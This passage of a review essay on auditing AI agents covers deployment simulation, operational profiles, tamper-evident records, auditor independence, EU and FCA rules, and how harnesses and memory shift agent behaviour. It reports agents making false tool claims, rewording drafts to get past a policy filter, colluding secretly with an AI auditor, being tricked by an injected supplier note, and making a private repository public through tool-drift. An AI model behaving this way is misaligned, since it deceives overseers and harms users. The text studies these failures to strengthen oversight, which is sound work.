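The simulation predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which the previous model's rate gave no reason to expect. But assuming no change from the previous model would have been more accurate than the simulation in four of the six rows, and for 9 of the 20 behaviours overall. The simulation also did no better than that assumption on the score the team had chosen in advance.

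OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation did better when behaviour changed substantially. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7. The simulation's median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

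The largest error, by a factor of 21, was for using the browser as a calculator. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The rate was still wrong, so the error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from the use of older conversations. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

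The simulation still relies on random sampling, so it cannot measure very rare behaviours. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common to be found reliably. With 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could be confident of finding any new kind that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 of them, provided that their audit notices everything that appears ten times or more. They suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards.

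Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on the world. An unreleased agent that replayed a user's task with live tools could delete the user's files a second time. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tool results for about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original run, the project's code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They asked a third model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had them.

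Each of these runs came with its own project, so the auditors sampled codebases, including any context files, in proportion to how often employees used them. OpenAI has since applied the method to a release. It simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whose use the rate describes

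A failure rate applies only to a particular mix of uses. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls this mix an "operational profile", a term from software engineering. The profile lists the situations a system meets and how often each occurs. The overall failure rate is the average of the rates in those situations, weighted by frequency. In one study that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were of the first kind, about 87% of the answers would be correct. With the opposite mix, about 59% would be. Testing more questions would make each score more precise, but the auditor would still have to specify which user's mix the overall estimate is for.

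For an agent, the profile has to cover tools, memories and instructions as well as requests, and small changes in it can affect the overall failure rate more than anything else does. Suppose an agent fails once in a million runs, but once in a thousand when it uses a particular MCP server. If 0.1% of runs use the server, the overall failure rate is about 2 in a million. If that share grows to 5%, the rate rises to about 51 in a million, although neither the model nor the harness has changed.

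None of the methods for estimating rare failures avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues give every version of a maths problem the same probability. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from random numbers and warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and do not study what happens when the distributions differ.

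Extrapolation is especially vulnerable to missing a rare but dangerous kind of configuration, because a random test can easily contain no example of it. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary configurations, and a line fitted to them could be accurate for those configurations but miss the dangerous kind.

Large samples can also contain less information than they seem to. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations may be worth far fewer than 2,000 independent ones. If an auditor's 2,000 runs come from 20 companies, each using one configuration, the auditor has seen only 20 configurations. Applying the rule of three to the number of runs would then give an upper bound that is much too low for the rate of bad behaviour at a twenty-first company.

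Zhao proposes stating the users and conditions as part of the claim. In an example about a customer-support assistant, the claim covers one version of the service, one group of customers and conversations about billing disputes. It holds if the auditor is 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of those conversations. If the sampled conversations are independent and representative, 119 without a serious failure are enough. This is a small audit, but its result would not apply to a bank's coding agent.

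### Who has the usage records

Supporters of this view reply that developers can draw the profile from their own records, so it is not really unknown. Williams and colleagues' results give this some support, because replaying people's conversations with an older model caused much smaller errors than flaws in the simulated environment did, even though people may talk to a new model differently. Where the records leave the frequencies uncertain, Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible profiles. In the example of the risky server, the auditor would report a rate between 2 and 51 in a million, depending on how popular the server becomes.

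But even a developer's records have gaps. The ChatGPT data in the study came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the interface that other companies use to build their own products. This probably left out many of the most unusual tools and instructions. The Codex data included only runs by OpenAI's staff where the full state of the code was available. Past records also can't show how people will use a tool that doesn't exist yet, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

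Auditors outside the company usually have no such records, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. From a sample of about 100,000 conversations, Sheahan and Carroll estimated how often recent OpenAI models misbehave. 95% of the estimates were within about a factor of ten of the real rate, which is surprisingly good for data that old.

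The six behaviours in the table were the exception, with errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so it contains few of the situations in which an agent goes wrong. Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets of long sessions in which agents use tools. The configuration files that Galster and colleagues collected from GitHub would supply part of such a dataset, but not the users' requests, the agents' memories or the tool results.

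Outside auditors often lack access to the model's internals as well. Developers generally do not publish their models' full reasoning, and without it, Sheahan and Carroll's estimates of how often a model hides its uncertainty became about three times less accurate. Methods that alter the model or read its internal representations need its weights or activations, which companies keep private for most leading models. An outside auditor who has only the model's replies can still use Kim and colleagues' procedure or Eshra and colleagues' staged method, but the results apply to prompts the auditor generated, not the ones people send.

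## The view that auditing must continue after release

The fifth view holds that auditing must continue after release because part of an agent's context, such as the pages it opens and the notes it saves, does not exist until someone uses the agent. Sampling, covering arrays and rate estimates help auditors predict what an agent will do. Auditors also need records of its operation to establish what it did, and rules for deciding when a change to the agent calls for new tests.

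### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, and writes and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible.

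The paper defines accountability as the ability to settle these matters. Auditability is a system's property of producing and keeping enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing means reconstructing behaviour from that evidence. Auditability has to come first, because an auditor cannot recover details that nobody recorded.

A sound verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether the action complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. The context is easy to overlook. Suppose the log shows the customer query and the email, but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, that the agent reworded it and tried again, or that a person approved the second version. The auditor then can't tell whether the email was routine or an attempt to get round the policy.

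Checking a record against a policy can return "undecidable" as well as "complied" or "violated". If a policy requires approval before every external email but the log has no field for approvals, the log can't show whether the policy was followed, even if it contains millions of events. A company should therefore write its policies before deciding which fields to record.

The paper's evidence that current agents fall short is indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects, using a scanner built by the same research group, found 617 security weaknesses and rated 269 of them critical. Most involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Such weaknesses make a record less trustworthy, but the scan did not measure what the projects record.

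### What a sufficient record holds

Suppose an insurer's agent sent the email, answering one customer's question with details from another customer's claim. The table shows what we might learn from a good record of the run. This invented incident includes several failures so that there is something to report for every item.

| Item in the record | What it shows | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
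| Model and harness versions | The vendor updated the harness two days earlier | Is this the agent that the auditor tested? |
| Complete context of each model call | Compaction had removed the rule against quoting other customers' files | What instructions and information did the model have? |
| Tool definitions | The customer search accepts a surname alone | What could the agent do, and how did the harness describe its tools to the model? |
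| Tool calls and results in full | The agent searched for "Martin" and received two customers' files | What did the agent do? |
| Memory reads and writes | A note from March recommends searching by surname because policy numbers often fail | Did an earlier session contribute, and which other runs read the same note? |
| Blocked attempts and approvals | A filter blocked the first draft and an employee approved the second | Did the email comply with policy, and who allowed it? |

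A log that recorded only tool names would show a search followed by an email, which is routine for this agent. Adding the full results would expose the mix-up, but the auditor might then blame the model alone. The other items point to causes that will recur, since the note will affect later sessions that load it and compaction could remove the rule again in any long session. The insurer can delete the note and make the harness reload the rule.

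Even a full record doesn't prove what caused an agent's behaviour. *Auditable Agents* points out that a trace contains what each step did but not what it relied on. If the model version is still available, the auditor can replay the recorded context many times, with and without the missing rule, to investigate the cause, much as Hagar compares configurations that differ in one component.

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the record. Hashes can help with this. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, anyone who alters an entry must also rewrite every later one to hide the change. A digital signature lets an outsider check the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

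### Registering a configuration and noticing changes

In the other half of the proposal, the company registers the configuration that an audit covers and compares the running agent with it, so that someone notices when the two no longer match. The company repeats some or all of the audit after certain changes.

The audit protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) shows what a register could contain. It begins with a signed inventory of the agent's tools, credentials, memory and the systems it acts on. A later step records the model version, the hosting, and the rules and guardrails in force at run time. Names and version numbers are not enough, because a package can silently load fewer rules than its version should have.

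The comparison needs care as well. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and found 298 pages whose hash had changed. Of these, 294 had exactly as many bytes as before, so a check based on length would have missed the changes. A hash can also miss changes if it covers only part of a page. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because it might not have read the whole page, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the monitoring program's size limit. The protocol therefore requires each important record to include whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out.

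Some differences concern what the agent is supposed to do rather than which files it has. Help Net Security's *Praxen* describes a free tool from the security company Exabeam that checks for these. A team writes a "Worker Remit" listing the agent's mission, authorised tools, approved channels and forbidden actions. Praxen compares this with the agent's code, deployment and logs before deployment and at each release. Because a coding agent does the comparison, two runs on the same evidence can report different findings. Exabeam's Steve Wilson calls the major findings highly stable, but for compliance work he recommends combining the findings of several runs in one report.

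It is less settled which changes should trigger a new audit. Jenkins and colleagues leave this to future research, including the questions of when a single certification is enough, what evidence justifies recertification, and who may suspend an approval. Repeating the whole audit after every change would be impractical for coding agents, because successive edits to a context file typically come about a day apart and even the nine-configuration design could take 261 runs.

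A graded rule would require less testing. A new model version could trigger the full audit, because earlier results came from a different model. A new MCP server could trigger tests of the configurations that include it, and an edited context file could trigger a few tests of the behaviour it mentions. Memory can change in every session, so retesting might start after a set number of new notes or on a set date, based on measurements of how much memory changes behaviour. The rule relies on small changes having small effects, and auditors can't tell from a register whether they do.

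### How independent the audit is

Exabeam has tested Praxen with Claude Code. If a company built an agent on Claude and had Claude check it, both might miss the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore score an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. They use "substrate" for the components that an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools, guardrails and hosting.

| Score | Who controls the auditor | Substrate shared with the agent | Quality of the evidence |
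|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model version, tools, guardrails and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Provider's logs, which the agent cannot edit but the provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, which expose later changes |
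| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from secure hardware, which also expose entries invented at the start |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it uses the agent's own model to read the agent's own account. This evidence scale is stricter than the one in *Auditable Agents*, where signed records are at the top. An outside witness matters because an operator who holds the signing key could rewrite the log and sign it again.

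The protocol has seven steps. The auditor makes the inventory, maps who controls and pays whom, compares the two substrates, grades the evidence, and runs behavioural tests. A named person then decides on the opinion, and the final report includes all three scores. If a vendor won't disclose its substrate, the score for that column cannot exceed 1.

The argument for scoring the substrate is that AI auditors with shared parts tend to miss the same faults. If the misses of *n* auditors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the panel is worth only

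*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. In a study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scores to an invented agent that checks a company's invoices. They consider four faults: a supplier's note that tricks the agent into suppressing a warning, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor. For each fault, they calculate the chance that an audit finds and reports it after the agent has missed it. The table gives the result for whichever fault is hardest to catch.

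| Audit arrangement | Scores (control, substrate, evidence) | Grade | Chance of catching the hardest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate substrate, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Suggested minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
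| Internal team, separate substrate, secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, separate substrate, secure hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

These percentages are based on assumptions, not measurements. For the internal team in the first row, the calculation assumes that 90% of the agent's misses come from parts it shares with the AI auditor, which therefore misses them too. The auditor catches nearly all of the rest, or 9.9% of the total. If the team reports 60% of what the auditor finds, the audit reveals 5.9% of the missed faults. Varying the two assumed figures gives a range of 2.0% to 15.7%. These estimates apply to the note and the duplicate invoice. The provider's logs contain no reliable trace of the other two faults, so in the worst case the audit reveals neither.

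On these assumptions, an internal team with a separate substrate and secure records does far better than an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. It also does better than the suggested high-risk minimum, despite its lower grade, but this second result depends on the assumed value of the top substrate score. A more cautious value reduces the team's 51.6% to 30.6%. The three scores are therefore more informative than the overall grade, though none of them measures whether the auditor tested for the right things.

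### What the law requires of systems that change

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal trigger for re-auditing. The version adopted in 2024 requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change not planned for in the original assessment that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Whether a change to an agent counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the original assessment planned for. If a provider's assessment anticipated that customers would connect their own MCP servers, connecting one might not count. The original assessment would then have to support a claim about configurations nobody had tested.

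It may also be unclear who has to act. As Jenkins and colleagues note, the Act assigns duties to roles such as provider and deployer, but one agent can combine a model, a harness, plugins and memory from different sources. The organisation responsible for a decision may not hold the logs needed to explain it.

The Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, does not require logs that reveal tampering. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

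The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on existing rules and on examples of good and poor practice. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) collects these examples from its supervision of firms and its work with them. It adds no new rules, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains, but it finds that some firms lacked structured testing and governance, which left gaps in auditability and documentation. The FCA also criticises some firms for not adapting their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. It wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses, and considers that agents need "continuous, conditional assurance".

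In November 2026 the FCA added expectations specifically for agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should be able to show how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, even when a supplier built it. A firm that doesn't notice when its supplier adds a tool would struggle to show these things.

### Objections and replies

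A record can't undo an action such as sending an email, but supporters reply that the software that writes the record can also stop the action. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of Aegis, a program from the same group. Aegis checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than the seconds a model takes to respond.

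By the rule of three, 48 successes rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and only for similar attacks. An agent that made 10,000 harmless calls a day would also trigger about 120 false alarms daily. When no simple rule can catch a failure, such as an email that reveals a customer's identity, the harm may well occur before anyone notices the failure, but the record can still help limit its spread. For example, the insurer could use the record to find every other run that read the faulty note.

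Another objection is that the records would be huge and intrusive. Storing them is probably easier than reviewing them. The context in the login example reached 19,700 tokens, or roughly 80 kilobytes of text, so 10,000 such runs a day would produce less than a gigabyte if the harness saved each piece of text once. But that is about 150 million words, far more than people could read, so auditors would have to sample the records or check them with software, and either method can miss things.

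Privacy is a more serious problem. Jenkins and colleagues warn that logging for accountability can become surveillance. A medical agent's records may contain intimate details about patients, and people with access could use them for unrelated purposes. Among other remedies, they suggest restricting who can see incident records and keeping routine data for less time than evidence a regulator might need. *Auditable Agents* also suggests redacting text or storing only its hash. A hash can confirm that a document produced later is the original, but it can't reveal what a lost document contained. Redaction can remove a field that a policy check needs. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that it has not established which privacy measures would leave enough detail for an audit.

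The last objection is that people want agents that remember their preferences and can use new tools, and a fixed configuration would prevent both. A possible compromise is to limit what the agent may do instead of specifying every setting, as Exabeam's Worker Remit does. A company could require approval for new tools and permissions while letting the agent write its own notes. However, this rule would not have stopped the insurer's faulty note, because the agent already had permission to use the tool that searched by surname.

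## How much configuration changes behaviour, and whether the parts interact

A company that retests only the part of an agent that changed assumes that the change doesn't affect the rest of the agent's behaviour. Much of the disagreement between the five views is about whether that is true. If configuration choices have small effects, or effects that add up, an auditor can test a few configurations and calculate the results for the others. But if the effect of one choice depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction, results from one configuration may not apply to another.

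Suppose an agent mishandles 2% of tasks in its basic configuration, 3% with only memory on and 5% with only a web tool. If the two effects are additive, it should mishandle 2 + 1 + 3 = 6% of tasks with both. If the auditor tests the two together and finds 20%, the interaction is 14 percentage points.

If the effects of the coding agent's 28 switches simply add up, an auditor needs to measure 29 failure rates, one for the basic configuration and one for each switch turned on alone. If pairs of switches can interact, the auditor needs another 378, for a total of 407. Interactions among three switches raise the total to 3,683, and if any number of switches can interact, the auditor has to measure all 268 million configurations. People who trust a small designed set of configurations expect interactions to involve only a few switches at a time, while pessimists expect them to involve many. An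 auditor who samples real use at random can estimate today's overall failure rate without knowing how the switches interact, but needs to know when users move to new combinations.

Random variation between runs makes the effects of configuration harder to measure. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, separates the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs. Without repeated runs, an auditor can easily mistake random variation for an effect of the model, the harness or their interaction.

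### Five choices in a research agent

The widest grid of configurations comes from Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. Their agent had to find a published specialist model, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies (a sign of their distance) from images, then work out how to run it and submit the results. They varied five things:

- the information the agent received, from the bare task to a full recipe (four levels)
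- whether it wrote out its reasoning and kept it in the context (three levels)
- how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer (four levels)
- its time limit, which was 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- its model, which was a small, medium or large version of Qwen3.5

That makes 432 configurations. They ran each one five times on four tasks, for 8,640 runs.

On three of the tasks, the specialist outperformed the agent's own model, and the score was the share of that gap the agent closed. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, or about 61% if all completed runs are counted. A single run is therefore a poor guide to a configuration. Averaging five runs cuts the variance due to chance to a fifth, so chance would account for about 19% of the variance between the averages instead of 54%.

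Repeated runs of the same configuration sometimes differed in whether they submitted an answer at all. On a task about RNA structure, 72% of configurations submitted an answer in some of their five runs and ran out of time in the others.

The table shows how much each choice mattered. An effect of 1 means that the best and worst levels of a choice differed, on average, by as much as the typical spread between repeated runs.

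| Choice | Classifying DNA | Galaxy redshifts | RNA structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Instruction to check | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The information given to the agent mattered most on every task. On the galaxy task, roughly 90% of completed runs without extra information did little or no better than a trivial guess. With the full recipe, every completed run matched the specialist. An auditor who tested only configurations with the recipe would have reported that the agent never fails when it submits an answer, and concluded that repeating the runs was pointless.

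The recipe had the opposite effect on the fourth task, a set of astronomy questions. The agent's large general model could answer 97% correctly by itself, and the specialist 67%. The agent still used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. Instructions for running the specialist lowered its average accuracy to 62%.

This task also gives some support to the view that a few tests are enough. The agent's worst fault, relying on a weaker tool, appeared in nearly every configuration, so almost any test would have exposed it. In a comparison using two models, the share of runs that checked the answer against reference data rose only from 19% with no checking instruction to 22% with the firmest one. That share roughly tripled when Wiedmann and colleagues gave the agent a tool that scored its answer, regardless of the prompt wording. An auditor of this agent could probably treat the four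 prompt wordings as one setting, but would have to test the tool separately.

Other choices did interact. Raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes increased the large model's score by 0.025, where 1 means closing the whole gap, but lowered the medium model's score by 0.030 and the small model's by 0.067. Weaker models may use the extra time to continue with a bad approach.

Part of the small model's loss is an artefact, though. A longer limit lets more runs finish, including some weak ones that would otherwise have had no score. The loss disappears among configurations with at least three completed runs at every limit. The evidence that extra time helps the large model is stronger than the evidence that it harms the others.

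The largest interaction, between information and model, explained 13% of the variance that the other terms left over on the RNA task. The choice of model explained 14.5% in an analysis without interactions, so the interaction was not minor.

Which settings mattered most also depended on the model. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the grid with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than information did on all three tasks. An auditor who used the Qwen results to decide which settings to test most would have prioritised the wrong ones for Claude.

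### A small average and large particular effects

Wiedmann and colleagues measured how well an agent did its work, while David Gringras, in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how safely six models answered questions in four configurations. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second (ReAct), it could reason in a loop and use a few simple tools. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy could revise it. The fourth (map-reduce) split the question into parts, used a separate call to the model to answer each part, and combined the results.

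The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinions), and whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Across 60,112 scored answers, the models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores within 2 percentage points of each other as equivalent, and ReAct and the critic met that standard.

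Map-reduce did worse partly because it changed the questions. Most were multiple choice, but the harness usually left out the answer options when it split a question into parts. The final call included the options, but it combined answers the model had written without seeing them. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. Much of the drop therefore reflects how the harness changed the test, and the models need not have become less safe. An auditor could see this from a record of each call's complete context.

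Map-reduce seemed to make almost no difference to sycophancy. The average share of answers that resisted the user's opinion went from 33.8% to 34.2%, but the results varied widely between models.

| Model | Resisted when asked directly | Resisted with map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
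| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |

Both results are correct because they measure different things. The average weights the five models about equally, so gains in some cancel losses in others. A company that uses only one model needs the figure for that model. If it runs Opus 4.6 and relies on the average, it will expect no change in a property that in fact got much worse.

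Averages over questions can mislead in the same way. The critic lowered safety by only 0.8 points overall, and it raised truthfulness by 4.1 points and resistance to sycophancy by 2.1. But on bias questions where the text supplied the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

A small share of variance can also hide a substantial effect. According to Gringras, the choice of harness explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. Yet the 0.5% includes map-reduce's 7.3-point drop, which amounts to one more unsafe answer in every 14. The share is small because each answer is either safe or unsafe, so single answers vary a great deal whatever the harness. With about 74% of answers safe, the variance of a single answer is 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.19. The variance between the four configurations' averages is about 0.0009, or roughly 0.5% of that. The 0.5% also leaves out interactions,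 so the opposite shifts of Opus and Llama contribute almost nothing to it.

These experiments only loosely resemble an audit of a working agent. The harnesses were simple, and the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with the relevant records. The scores also measure answers to test questions rather than actions.

### One model in several harnesses

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested coding agents in harnesses that people use every day. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool. They also reran unchanged configurations, which gave them a baseline for judging the effect of changing the harness.

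On the 45 hardest tasks in a set of real software bugs, a rerun switched the outcome between pass and fail for a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%. No harness was consistently best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses with the same model were within 5 points, even allowing for uncertainty.

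Moving a model from one of these harnesses to another usually made about as much difference as rerunning it in the same one. This is good evidence that a few tests are enough, at least for checking whether these harnesses fix bugs.

There were exceptions, and which harness did better depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, although the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

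Liu and Han found a likely cause of the Qwen result. Each harness limits the length of a single model response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though chance could explain the improvement.

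If this explanation is right, the failure occurs only when a model writes very long responses and the harness does not continue them. A pairwise array with model and harness among its factors would include this combination. The cause is also ordinary software behaviour, which an engineer could find by reading OpenCode's code.

The reruns also revealed a false positive. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run of the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Someone who had done only that run would have reported an effect of the harness, but over both runs together the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

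Earlier comparisons mostly lacked this check. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks, once each. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, and chance could explain every gap except the largest. Tokens used per solved task differed 40-fold. Each harness also had its own pattern of failures, which recurred with both models, so this effect of the harness did carry over from one model to the other.

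Other studies point towards stronger interactions. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well model rankings agree across harnesses, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, but 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The 0.15 figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. According to Liu and Han, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found a significant interaction between harness and model on general assistant tasks.

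Harnesses may matter more for browsing than for fixing bugs, because a web page can be presented to the model in many ways, whereas source code is already text. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* also found that a harness can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. This finding should be read with caution, because Liu and Han saw much the same pattern when they repeated a run.

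All of these studies count completed tasks. The experiments on context files showed that a configuration change can alter the commands an agent runs while leaving its success rate almost the same. Agents running in two harnesses with equal scores might therefore still differ in how carefully they handle a user's files.

### One sentence of memory

Hagar used the TRACE software to measure how much a single sentence of memory can change an agent's behaviour. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles, one of which promoted a false or unsupported claim. The agent had either no memory or one of nine short notes about the user, and Hagar repeated each combination ten times, for 3,000 trials in all.

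One of the notes was a placebo about the user keeping a houseplant on their desk. On average it had no detectable effect, which suggests that the content of a note matters and not just its presence. Two of the 30 single-model comparisons between the placebo and no memory showed an effect at the 5% significance level, but chance alone would produce one or two.

The other notes had clearer effects. A note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher appear among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A note that the user was a Republican moved the balance of the first three sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. The shift for a Democrat was smaller and could have been due to chance.

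Another note said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. Averaged over the six models, it made the agent cite the article with the false claim 6.3 percentage points more often, but the effect differed widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article in 24% of answers without the note and 54% with it. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 6% to 20%, although this change was not significant with 50 pairs of trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cited the article slightly less often with the note, and the three GPT models never cited it in either condition.

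An auditor who tested this note on a GPT model would have concluded that it was harmless. The difference may partly reflect citation habits, since the Claude models typically cited six or seven of the ten articles and the GPT models about three. The count also includes answers that criticised the claim, so citing an article does not always mean endorsing it. Some of the other effects are arguably what users want, because a person who likes Reuters may be glad to see it cited.

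In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes about a user's private life would affect how agents did professional tasks to which the notes were irrelevant. In one example, the notes say that the user likes to skim novels. The agent then has to merge a large product catalogue and can choose between a quick and a comprehensive check of the data. Choosing the quick check because of the note about novels would be an error, which they call tool-drift.

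They wrote 105 such scenarios and tested eight models. When the notes expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift, 38% to 83% of the critical settings in the tool call changed for the worse, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% when the notes were neutral but of the same length and style.

Dabas and colleagues describe the result as a worst-case stress test, so these rates do not estimate how often such drift happens in use. For each scenario, a language model wrote a first version, tested it on GPT-5.2 and revised it over four attempts to make the drift as large as possible. The researchers kept the highest-scoring attempt if it passed a human check. The test shows that such failures exist and are not limited to GPT-5.2, since most of the other models drifted more even though the scenarios were tuned on GPT-5.2.

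The notes often shared words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". To test how much the effect depended on this overlap, the researchers swapped in notes about the same trait from other scenarios, with no words in common. The effect was then 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its rate from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% for neutral notes.

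Real tools have settings of this kind too. Dabas and colleagues used a language model to scan the descriptions of 6,062 tools on 288 MCP servers, and it flagged 10% as susceptible to drift. They then tried to provoke drift in copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. If those proportions hold for the rest, a deliberate attempt could provoke drift in about 14% of all the tools. In one case, the agent made a private code repository public.

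Here the interaction is between the memory and the tool. A note about impatience is harmless when the agent's tools have no speed setting, and the tool works properly until such a note appears. Testing each part separately would miss the problem. A covering array could also miss it if the auditor represented "memory on" with a few mundane notes, because the array would pair memory with every tool but never include a note about impatience.

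### Which interactions researchers have measured

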